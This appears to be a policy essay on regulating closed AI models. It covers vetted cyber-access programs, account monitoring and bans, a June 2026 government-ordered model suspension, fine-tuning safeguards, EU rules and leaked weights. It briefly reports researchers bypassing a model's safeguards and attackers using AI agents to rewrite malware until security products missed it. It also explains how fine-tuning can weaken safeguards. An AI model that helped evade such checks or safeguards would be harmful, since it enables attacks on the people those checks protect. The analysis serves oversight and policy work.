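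Passing these checks doesn't unlock help in other fields. Anthropic's biology safeguards stay on in every tier of the Cyber Verification Program, and Daybreak approval leaves OpenAI's other safeguards in place. That seems right, because a certificate in attack testing doesn't show that someone can be trusted with detailed answers about pathogens. A program for biologists would presumably have to check, for example, laboratory affiliation and research oversight. A law that treated "trusted access" as a single status could credit a company for checks unrelated to the danger in question.

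### What the programs have achieved

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software added 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 have so far been rated high or critical severity. The partner figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as high.

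An outside review, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), gives a less favorable picture, based on the public list of flaws that Anthropic has found in open-source software. By 2 November the list contained 37,966 findings, but Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed, or about 0.6%. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had judged that 19 of the 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service were not vulnerabilities.

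VulnCheck is a security company with its own products to sell, and its figures leave out much of the project. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that only the open-source work is visible from outside. When a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly fixes it, the fix doesn't appear in Anthropic's list. So the low number of public fixes doesn't establish that the project failed, and the survey can't show how many of the 129,000 flaws partners have repaired. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

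These results concern AI's help to defenders, which Anterola and colleagues' central estimates leave out. But they don't show that the checks keep misusers out, because a program's members could find thousands of flaws even if a few of them were criminals.

### Evidence that checks fail

The clearest evidence of checks failing comes from ordinary accounts. In early 2026 Anthropic described fraudulent accounts whose users were copying its models' outputs, which another developer can use to train a competing model. All of these accounts had passed whatever checks Anthropic applied at sign-up. Copying a model takes many requests, so it should be easier to notice than criminal use of a single account for a week.

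The episode is a strong reason not to assume that the provider of a public API knows who is using it. It is much weaker evidence about trusted-access programs, which require far more than an ordinary account does. It doesn't show how often a false identity or a front company would get through those programs' checks, and a lighter designation would depend on that rate.

Checks can also shut out legitimate users. On OpenAI's user forum, in a thread called *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, someone described passing verification, receiving a welcome email and losing access a day later. When the user restarted the process, the account came up as ineligible. In another thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user reported much the same thing on 19 August. A few complaints can't show how common this is, but they show that users can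 lose access without having misused the model. A regulator counting closed accounts as proof of good vetting would have to separate those closed for misuse from those closed for other reasons.

### Privacy, exclusion and company discretion

The checks place a heavy burden on honest users. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's program as an exchange in which security specialists accept closer monitoring to get models without the usual filters. They may have good reason to hesitate, because their requests can contain details of unfixed flaws, and a store of such requests would be valuable to attackers.

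One reply is that most people don't need the program, because Anthropic's public models will still review code, fix known problems and help sort security alerts. Customers with stricter needs can seek an exemption from data retention, and OpenAI also offers zero retention under a separate arrangement. But less retention can mean less evidence when something goes wrong. To address this for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI generally requires a separate safety-processing system for API projects that don't retain data. A law giving credit for trusted access would need to account for what the company can still detect for exempt customers, who may include some of its largest.

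Small organisations have a different complaint, that the entry requirements can exclude capable applicants. Individuals can't apply for the upper tiers at either company, however skilled they are. A new testing firm might do excellent work but lack the credentials, staff or managed devices that Anthropic wants. Foreign organisations may also wonder how they will fare in a review that involves the US government, which had already influenced access to an earlier model. *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol to a small vetted group at the government's request.

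The companies have responded mainly with money and selected partnerships. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. OpenAI has also offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government for defending civilian infrastructure. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), and offers open-source projects free scans. These measures help people who can't afford access more than those who can pay but don't qualify, although a free scan or a vetted security firm can give the second group some of the benefit without their own account.

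Admitting more users can make a trusted-access program fairer and more useful, but it also gives a regulator less reason to lighten the model's designation. Subsidies don't remove this tension. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. If a program admitted 200,000 applicants and its checks wrongly admitted one misuser for every 1,000 approvals, it would have 200 misusers. At the same error rate, there would be none or one among the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing.

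Applicants also depend on the company's judgement. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI tells people who fail verification to review the requirements and follow the instructions in their notice. Some of this discretion is defensible, because companies need to act quickly when an account looks dangerous, and publishing every reason for a rejection would help dishonest applicants improve their applications.

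That defence doesn't extend to letting developers decide whether their own checks are good enough for lighter legal duties. Government involvement in Specialized Access provides some outside judgement, but only about who gets into that one tier. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large security projects of this kind. Such a body could test the checks with made-up applications and hear applicants' appeals. It would have to keep testing, because Anthropic and OpenAI both reorganised their tiers within eight months of launching their first programs.

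## Monitoring use and withdrawing access

Identity checks will let in some people who mean harm, and some honest customers will turn to misuse later. The provider then has to notice the misuse and stop it. How well it does this determines the chance that a misuser is not removed in time, which is another factor in the formula for expected misuses. The provider can remove one user, change the safeguards for everyone, or withdraw the model.

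### From usage policy to ban

A usage policy is the part of a provider's terms that lists prohibited uses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the copying of models. A policy gives the provider grounds to end a user's service, but the provider has to find the violation first.

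Smaller AI systems called classifiers do the first screening by checking requests and answers during a conversation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos-class model. They block clearly harmful requests, cybersecurity requests that could serve either attack or defence, and a wide range of probably harmless requests. The user gets a notice, and the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. This penalty is mild because the customer keeps the account.

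Some misuse shows up only as a pattern. For example, 500 slightly different emails to an embassy look like a phishing campaign, even if each one is polite and looks innocent on its own. Anthropic therefore also analyses use after the fact, and its investigators follow up tips from partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. They work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. The company then bans the accounts, adjusts its filters and sometimes alerts governments or other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation into a scam operation in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp.

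People need to review the accounts a filter flags because, on a popular service, most flags will be wrong. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom misuse it, and its filter flags 90% of the misusers and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 misusers and about 100,000 honest users, so fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts would belong to a misuser. In a program with 5,000 vetted users, the same filter would wrongly flag about five people, and staff could phone each of them. Monitoring, like vetting, probably works much better for a small tier than for a public API.

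### What the bans show

Providers do catch misusers. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and says it included only bans with enough detail to study. OpenAI (2025) says it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of misusers between February 2024 and October 2025. Google (2026) also disables accounts that misuse its Gemini models.

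None of these figures shows what share of misusers the companies caught. A company that banned 832 hackers would have caught most of them if there were 900, but fewer than 2% if there were 50,000. More bans next year could mean better detection or just more misuse.

Anthropic's September report covers cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. The misusers worked with the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on its Fable or Mythos models except one case of copying, as expected if strong safeguards and vetting work. But Fable had been in service for only about two months by the end of August, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it noticed.

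### Harm done before detection

Banning a user can come too late to prevent harm. Anthropic describes a hacking operation that used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen files, and links it to Russian state espionage. When a security product recognised the hackers' malicious software, AI agents rewrote the software until it went undetected. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Anthropic disrupted the operation, but the hackers still had the records.

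SecurityBrief UK reports that one group used Google's Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and that Google later saw phishing attempts against those accounts. Google disabled assets associated with the group, but by then the group had its list of targets, and a provider cannot take back answers it has already delivered.

The report on Anthropic's cases also describes criminals, suspected of working with the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole a company's AI API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In another break-in, they went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

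A simple model shows why this difference in speed matters. If a misuser faces the same chance of removal at every moment, and removal takes an average time *T*, then the chance of stopping a task that lasts a time *t* before it ends is:

**1 − e^(−t/T)**

| Average time to removal | Chance of stopping a three-hour attack | Chance of stopping a three-week project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | Nearly 100% |
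| 1 day | 12% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 weeks | 0.6% | 63% |

Real detection is less regular than this. A conspicuous attack would probably be noticed sooner than average, and a careful one later. Still, bans seem to do little about quick attacks unless detection takes only an hour or so, and much more about projects that take weeks. Monitoring might therefore be more useful against novices working slowly on a pathogen than against hackers breaking into computer networks, provided that the company recognises the novices' requests as part of such a project.

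Threat reports would be far more useful to a regulator if they gave the time from the first prohibited request to the ban in every case, including the slow ones, because a count of banned accounts doesn't show how long each ban took.

Companies sometimes act before an attack does damage. Google found an attacker with a tool for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. It believes the attacker developed the tool with AI, and says its discovery may have prevented a large attack. But Google credits this to its own search for threats, which a company could carry out whatever model the attacker had used.

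### How misusers avoid detection or come back

Investigators need records, but under some business customers' contracts the provider keeps none. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but if a partner sends a tip a week later, nobody can look back at what the customer did. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention when it launched Fable 5, to study attacks on the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company acknowledged that this had real drawbacks with customers. Thirty days of records would cover all of a three-week misuse campaign that the company noticed promptly, but not the early stages of one it discovered after three months.

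When customers come through a reseller or cloud platform, the provider may see a single business account for thousands of users. If one of them misuses the model, the provider can either close the account, which cuts off the honest users too, or rely on the reseller to find the person responsible.

Criminals have their own version of this trade. Security Affairs' *Google*, an article about one of Google's threat reports, describes a black market in stolen API keys. It also mentions Xanthorox, which was advertised as a private AI built for crime but ran on a mixture of commercial and open-source tools. A provider whose model powers such a product has never dealt with the product's users.

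Misusers also spread their work across accounts and companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to cheat young men in Indonesia. A provider can link such accounts if they share, for example, a payment card or a style of request. Linking activity across companies is harder. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that misusers may use different companies' models at different stages, so each provider might see only a few harmless-looking steps.

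Banned users can also return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation, probably Russian, came back and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. How long a ban keeps someone out depends on how hard it is to open another account. If signing up takes only an email address, a banned user can be back in minutes, but requiring a photo ID and a hardware key would make returning harder. A regulator should be wary of counting identity checks and revocation as separate protections, because revocation is less effective when identity checks are weak.

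### The June 2026 suspension

Removing users one by one doesn't help much when the weakness is in the safeguards, because the next user can exploit it too. The provider then has to repair the safeguards for everyone or withdraw the model. Anthropic did both in June 2026.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Amazon researchers then reported that they had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws.

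The two sides disagreed about how serious this was, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic called the finding narrow and said other public models could find the same flaws. It later tested several less capable models, including some of its own, and reported that they could find them too.

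On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using the two models. The order applied both inside and outside the United States, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for every customer. Fortune reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the letter arrived (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Amazon's cloud business, which also hosted the models, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8,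 stayed available.

Anthropic says Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its withdrawal in a single evening is the best evidence so far that a company can take a widely deployed model out of use. A company that has published a model's weights cannot do this.

About 200 organisations had received a related model, Claude Mythos Preview, the version from April. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, citing Bloomberg, reported that some of them still had it, and Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed that they did. This may be because the order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But Anthropic now told the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, that it would not get access, although the company had invited the agency to join Glasswing. It was unclear how Anthropic was making these decisions.

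Government bodies lost access as well. Parts of the US National Security Agency could no longer use Mythos 5, according to GovCon Wire. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the order also ended access for the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models.

Service came back in stages:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
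| 9 June | Public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| 26 June | No change | The government approves more than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | The government lifts its controls | The government lifts its controls |
| 1 July | Worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with cloud platforms to follow | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding others |

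The 26 June approval came in a second letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It covered more than 100 institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter allowed foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed organisations to use Mythos 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

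Anthropic could restore access selectively even though it had been unable to withdraw it selectively. It already knew which organisations were its customers, and the exemption for their foreign staff meant that it didn't have to find out anyone's nationality. A provider can quickly sort customers only by facts it has already recorded. A government that wants to be able to cut off one group of users, such as residents of a certain country or everyone who came through a certain reseller, would have to tell providers in advance what to record. Collecting this information would be much easier for a vetted tier than for a public service.

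The controls ended on terms that had little to do with nationality. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) noted that it was still unclear what had changed about access by foreign nationals, the subject of the order.

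The clearest change was a new safeguard, a classifier that Anthropic trained and government researchers tested. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it would also make Fable refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards.

The case is weaker evidence about whether a provider would withdraw a model because of misuse. The letter's stated reason was a fear of future misuse. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, officials were worried about military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries. Anthropic complied, but it opposed the order and called it a misunderstanding. If the company was right that the finding was minor, it had good reason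 to keep selling the model, while if the government was right, the company sold a dangerous model until an order stopped it. Either way, the provider's own monitoring did not lead it to withdraw the model, so a lighter designation could not safely rely on the provider doing this unprompted.

### The cost to customers

Withdrawing a model cuts off everyone who was using it properly. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, depended on Anthropic's models and had Canadian developers working from Canada. It sued the government on 23 June, claiming that the shutdown threatened the company's existence.

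Security teams lost tools they were using to find flaws. More than 100 technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Google and Zoom, asked the administration to lift the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes their complaint that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said defenders had only a short time to prepare before attackers made full use of such models, and that the shutdown had shortened it.

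Customers who could switch to another model still had work to do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool that might call the two models, including tools that switch automatically to the newest version, and to reroute or disable them. Companies also needed to check whether another vendor was still sending their requests to a suspended model. Moving to Opus 4.8 could keep a business running, but the business might have to review its data rules and promises to customers again.

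How much credit a provider should get for being able to revoke access depends partly on how disruptive revocation would be. The more hospitals, banks and software companies build on a model, the more reluctant both the provider and the government will be to switch it off. A threat to withdraw a widely used model over a moderate risk may not be believable. Keeping an older model ready as a substitute would reduce the disruption, and so would repairing the safeguards while the model stays up, if the danger is not too urgent.

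Regulators may also lose developers' cooperation. A lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would volunteer for government testing if it thought the tests were inaccurate and could end in a shutdown.

### The dispute over legal authority

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a tool in export control law for privately notifying one company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. It had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

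Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern. The law firm thought the second ground had some factual support, given what the models could reportedly do, but knew of no precedent for using it against every foreign person.

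It is harder to say whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the rules restrict the "release" of technology or source code to foreigners, and that a user who sends a question and gets an answer sees neither. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

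The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through its answers, so access amounts to release. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that people can also, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

The other reply is that some answers are controlled technology. Rozenshtein pointed out that the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include tools for cyberattacks. This seems the better argument, because the user does receive the answer. But it supports a ban on dangerous answers more readily than a ban on all use, and the letter named whole models. Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible overall, but thought a complete ban on foreign users would depend on whether Anthropic's filters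 worked, which was the point in dispute.

Legion's lawsuit might have settled some of this, but the company dropped it after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. If a government gave closed models a lighter designation because it could order their withdrawal, it would want firmer authority than this. Anthropic has said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process, and Rozenshtein wants Congress to create one.

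Washington's power over the models creates a further problem for governments outside the United States. This power, which some European lawmakers described as a "kill switch", let the US government cut off European users overnight but gave European authorities no means of ordering a withdrawal themselves.

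## Fine-tuning and other deeper access to closed models

Anthropic could withdraw two models in an evening because they ran only on its own servers and those of its hosting partners. But some customers of closed models can do more than send requests. A provider may relax the safeguards for them, let them retrain the model, or install a copy on their machines. None of this requires publishing the weights, so a law that regulated "API-only" models more lightly would need to specify which arrangements qualify.

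| Access | Who holds the weights | Safeguards | Monitoring and revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | Provider and its hosts | Provider sets them | Provider can do both |
| Relaxed safeguards | Provider and its hosts | Provider removes some for approved users | Provider can do both |
| Fine-tuning API | Provider and its hosts | Customer's training can change how the model responds, but the provider can keep separate filters | Provider can do both |
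| Customer-hosted copy | Customer as well | Customer may be able to change them | Usually need the customer's cooperation |

Among the forms of deeper access, relaxing a model's safeguards gives up the least control. Besides the vetted cybersecurity tiers, OpenAI has a special access program that offers some life-science users a less restricted version of its services, according to its developer guide, *Safety checks*. The model stays on OpenAI's servers, and the company can still cut off anyone who abuses it.

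Permission to relax one safeguard does not always extend to others. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described an organisation that had Microsoft's approval to change the content filters on its deployed models. Microsoft's checks still rejected the organisation's training data because it contained violent content, which the organisation needed to train a text classifier.

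### How a fine-tuning service works

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. In the standard version, which OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* explains, a customer uploads sample requests paired with the answers it wants. OpenAI trains the chosen model on these examples and hosts the altered version for that customer, who can send it requests by name but doesn't receive its weights. A law firm might do this to get contract summaries in its house style. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and says it sees improvements with 50 to 100. Its sample job, with ten questions about the weather, took about 15 minutes.

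Researchers have found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The provider can respond by choosing which models customers may fine-tune, screening their training data, testing the fine-tuned model and monitoring its use.

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, screens customers' fine-tuning data before training starts. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, describes software that checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. The training job fails if the software finds material above a set level of severity. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and blocks it if harmful answers are too frequent. Customers can't change these limits.

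OpenAI tests the fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and advice on committing illegal acts. Each category has its own pass mark, and OpenAI won't deploy a model that fails.

These tests look more like general content moderation than a check for catastrophic misuse. Neither company's list has a separate category for biological weapons or cyberattacks, although OpenAI's category for illegal acts could cover both. A pass mark that tolerates a few harmful answers also suits hate speech better than instructions for making a pathogen, where one accurate answer may be enough to cause serious harm. A regulator giving credit for lower biological risk would need results from a test of biological misuse.

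The result can also depend on when the company runs the test. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a customer reported that a model failed after an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same settings, had passed. A reply said OpenAI had made an update to stop this happening again. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, users complained that OpenAI had rejected their training files as unsafe without a clear explanation. These complaints don't show how common such errors are, but they are a reason to record which version of a test a model passed.

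Microsoft's service keeps only the decision on whether the customer may deploy the model, so an auditor has little to review. The auditor could still run new tests, because the fine-tuned model stays on Microsoft's servers.

Once a model is in use, OpenAI sorts requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If it continues past a set period, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that business customers label each request with a code for the person who made it, so that OpenAI can block one user instead of the whole business. OpenAI introduced these checks with GPT-5, and the models in its fine-tuning guide are older than that, so a regulator would want to confirm that the checks also cover fine-tuned models.

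Fine-tuning mainly raises one factor in the formula for expected misuses, the chance that safeguards fail. If safeguards failed completely for everyone who got access in the invented example, unskilled misusers would succeed 1.5 times instead of 0.3, and skilled ones 1.62 times instead of 1.13. Identity checks and revocation would still keep the total well below the 12 successes with an open model. But if each skilled success did 100 times as much harm as an unskilled one, fine-tuning could halve the benefit of closed release, even if nobody copied the weights. Closed release would then reduce total harm by only 22% compared with open release, down from 46% when the safeguards worked as assumed.

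### Which models customers can fine-tune in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retirement dates. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service. On 2 July it shut out those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and the models they have already trained will run until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

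The guide to standard fine-tuning lists only GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and two smaller versions of it. OpenAI had scheduled the smallest for shutdown on 23 October.

Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists a newer model, GPT-5 from August 2025, as available only by invitation. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model attempts tasks, a grader chosen by the customer scores the answers, and the training favours answers that score well. Jobs pause when their cost reaches $5,000, but the customer can resume them with no further limit on spending. The pause therefore protects the customer's budget but does little to limit how far the customer can change the model.

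Older models can remain important after newer ones are released. In February 2026, Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o for existing customers. According to the company's blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

According to the software company Tessl, Google's cloud still offers fine-tuning for Gemini, and Amazon's offers it for Claude. Which versions they include is less clear, and this matters because a regulator should care much more about fine-tuning of the strongest models than of small or old ones. The OpenAI and Microsoft guides list no GPT-6 model, but either company could add one, so a lighter designation would need to lapse or come up for review if that happened.

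### Copies on a customer's machines

A bank or government agency may want to run a closed model on its own machines so that sensitive data never leaves its network. Solaiman and colleagues add that hosting a model locally guarantees access to the same version and avoids depending on an outside company. They also warn that outsiders are less able, or unable, to monitor local copies.

Suppose a defence ministry runs a closed model on a network with no internet connection. The provider chose the customer and can set conditions by contract, but it can't see the requests, update the filters remotely or switch the model off. After an order like the one Anthropic received in June, the ministry itself would have to delete its copy, and the provider might have to trust the ministry's statement that it had done so.

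The provider could encrypt the weights, or supply software that stops working unless the provider renews it. Either measure would restore some control, but a ministry that needs the model in an emergency may refuse to let the provider disable it.

Each copy of the weights also gives thieves another place to steal them from. If each site had a 1% chance of theft per year, independent of the others, the chance of at least one theft across 20 sites would be about 18% per year.

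A company could not avoid a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act by copying its model onto a customer's infrastructure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count both this and API access as placing the model on the market, which is when a company legally becomes its provider.

### The EU's one-third rule

The guidelines also address who is responsible after someone alters a model. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It decides case by case whether the original provider or the customer made the change. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor, for example when a model is fine-tuned through an API.

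The company running the API keeps the weights, which suggests that it, rather than the customer, may count as having altered the model. If so, the change is part of the original model's life cycle, throughout which the company must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks.

If the customer counts as the modifier, it becomes a provider only when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the line is:

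**(3 × 10^25) / 3 = 10^25 FLOP**

Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. One tutorial from Microsoft trains a model on 4,800 tokens ten times over, or 48,000 tokens in all. The Commission estimates training compute for many language models as 6 × the number of parameters (the individual values that make up the weights) × the number of training tokens. If the original model had 500 billion parameters, an invented figure, the same job would use:

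**6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4.8 × 10^4) ≈ 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP**

That is about one 70-millionth of the threshold. One A100 chip could do that much arithmetic in about eight minutes at its rated speed. A customer that trained on 100 million tokens would still use less than 1/30,000 of the threshold. By the same formula, it would need to train on about 3.3 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, a third of what the original developer used.

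Customers of closed models often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission uses a limit of a third of the general threshold for systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For this model, that limit is lower than the one based on its actual training compute, but it is still more than 20 million times what the tutorial job would use.

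The rule is a sensible way to identify modifications that produce a substantially new model. The Commission uses a fraction of the original compute because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation, and it doesn't want to discourage people from modifying small models. But a change that matters for safety can use a tiny fraction of the original compute. Making a model more likely to reveal dangerous knowledge it already has doesn't take trillions of tokens of new training.

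Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could decide that a small change had significantly increased systemic risk, but this seems unlikely. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed the one-third threshold, and most fine-tuning falls below it.

A good reason not to lower the threshold much is that every shop that trained a chatbot on its catalogue could become the provider of a model with systemic risk, and few shops could test one properly. The company that holds the weights is better placed to do so. The Commission says the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above the threshold will change systemic risk, which suggests that it can be expected to consider smaller ones, even though they fall outside the rule for modifiers.

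That works less well for a copy on a customer's machines, because the customer controls the weights and may retrain the model without telling anyone. The retraining would almost certainly stay below the one-third threshold, and the original provider might never learn that there was anything to assess. The EU's AI Office may have to deal with such cases now that it can enforce these duties. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

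### Deciding when fine-tuned models deserve credit

A law could deny credit for closed release to any model that customers can fine-tune. Regulators could check this easily, and it would place little burden on OpenAI at present. The rule should apply to each model separately, so that a company doesn't lose credit for its newest model because customers can fine-tune an old one. But the rule would discourage companies from offering fine-tuning, which is useful. Some customers would probably switch to open-weight models, which they can retrain without any provider checking the data or the result.

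Another option is to keep the credit but require the provider to test every tuned model before hosting it. The provider would compare it with the original on the dangers that justified the credit, and refuse to host it if its safeguards were clearly weaker. This directly addresses the risk that tuning weakens safeguards, but it could be expensive. A company with 10,000 tuned models would have to rely mainly on automated tests, which may miss problems that expert testers would find.

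Limiting fine-tuning to vetted users would reduce the number of models to test. Microsoft offers GPT-5 fine-tuning by invitation, which shows that a company can restrict the service. But neither an invitation nor OpenAI's rule that only active customers can continue fine-tuning establishes that anyone has checked what the customer intends to do. Vetting would have to cover who will use the tuned model as well as who trains it. Even then, it wouldn't catch an honest customer whose training weakened the safeguards by accident.

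For the most capable models, requiring both vetting and testing seems better than banning fine-tuning. A provider that can't produce the test results should get no credit. This approach can't work for a copy that a customer hosts and can retrain alone, because the provider couldn't test the new version. Such a copy should get no credit unless the provider can show that technical limits prevent retraining.

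## Closed models whose weights later became public

In January 2024, a language model nicknamed Miqu appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and people began testing and sharing it. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral had trained the model so the company could start working quickly with a few selected customers.

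The weights of other closed models became public because the developers chose to release them, sometimes within days of launch. A developer planning a release can tell the authorities, wait and run more tests first, but a leak comes without warning. In both cases, a lighter designation given because the model was closed would no longer fit.

### Two leaks and five planned releases

| Model | First release | Weights public | Gap | Cause |
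|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | 14 February 2019 (announcement only) | 5 November 2019 | Nearly 9 months | OpenAI's staged release |
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023, to approved researchers | 3 March 2023 | 1 week | Leak |
| Miqu | Date unknown, to selected customers | January 2024 | Unknown | Leak by a customer's employee |
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | 17 March 2024 | About 4 months | xAI's decision |
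| Grok 2.5 | 2024 | August 2025 | About 8 months or more | xAI's decision |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 or later | At least 1 week | Moonshot's decision |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 12 days | Moonshot's decision |

Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. A week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan. CyberScoop reported that copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks and that someone asked Meta to add one of the links to the project's GitHub page. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta said it would continue its open research practices.

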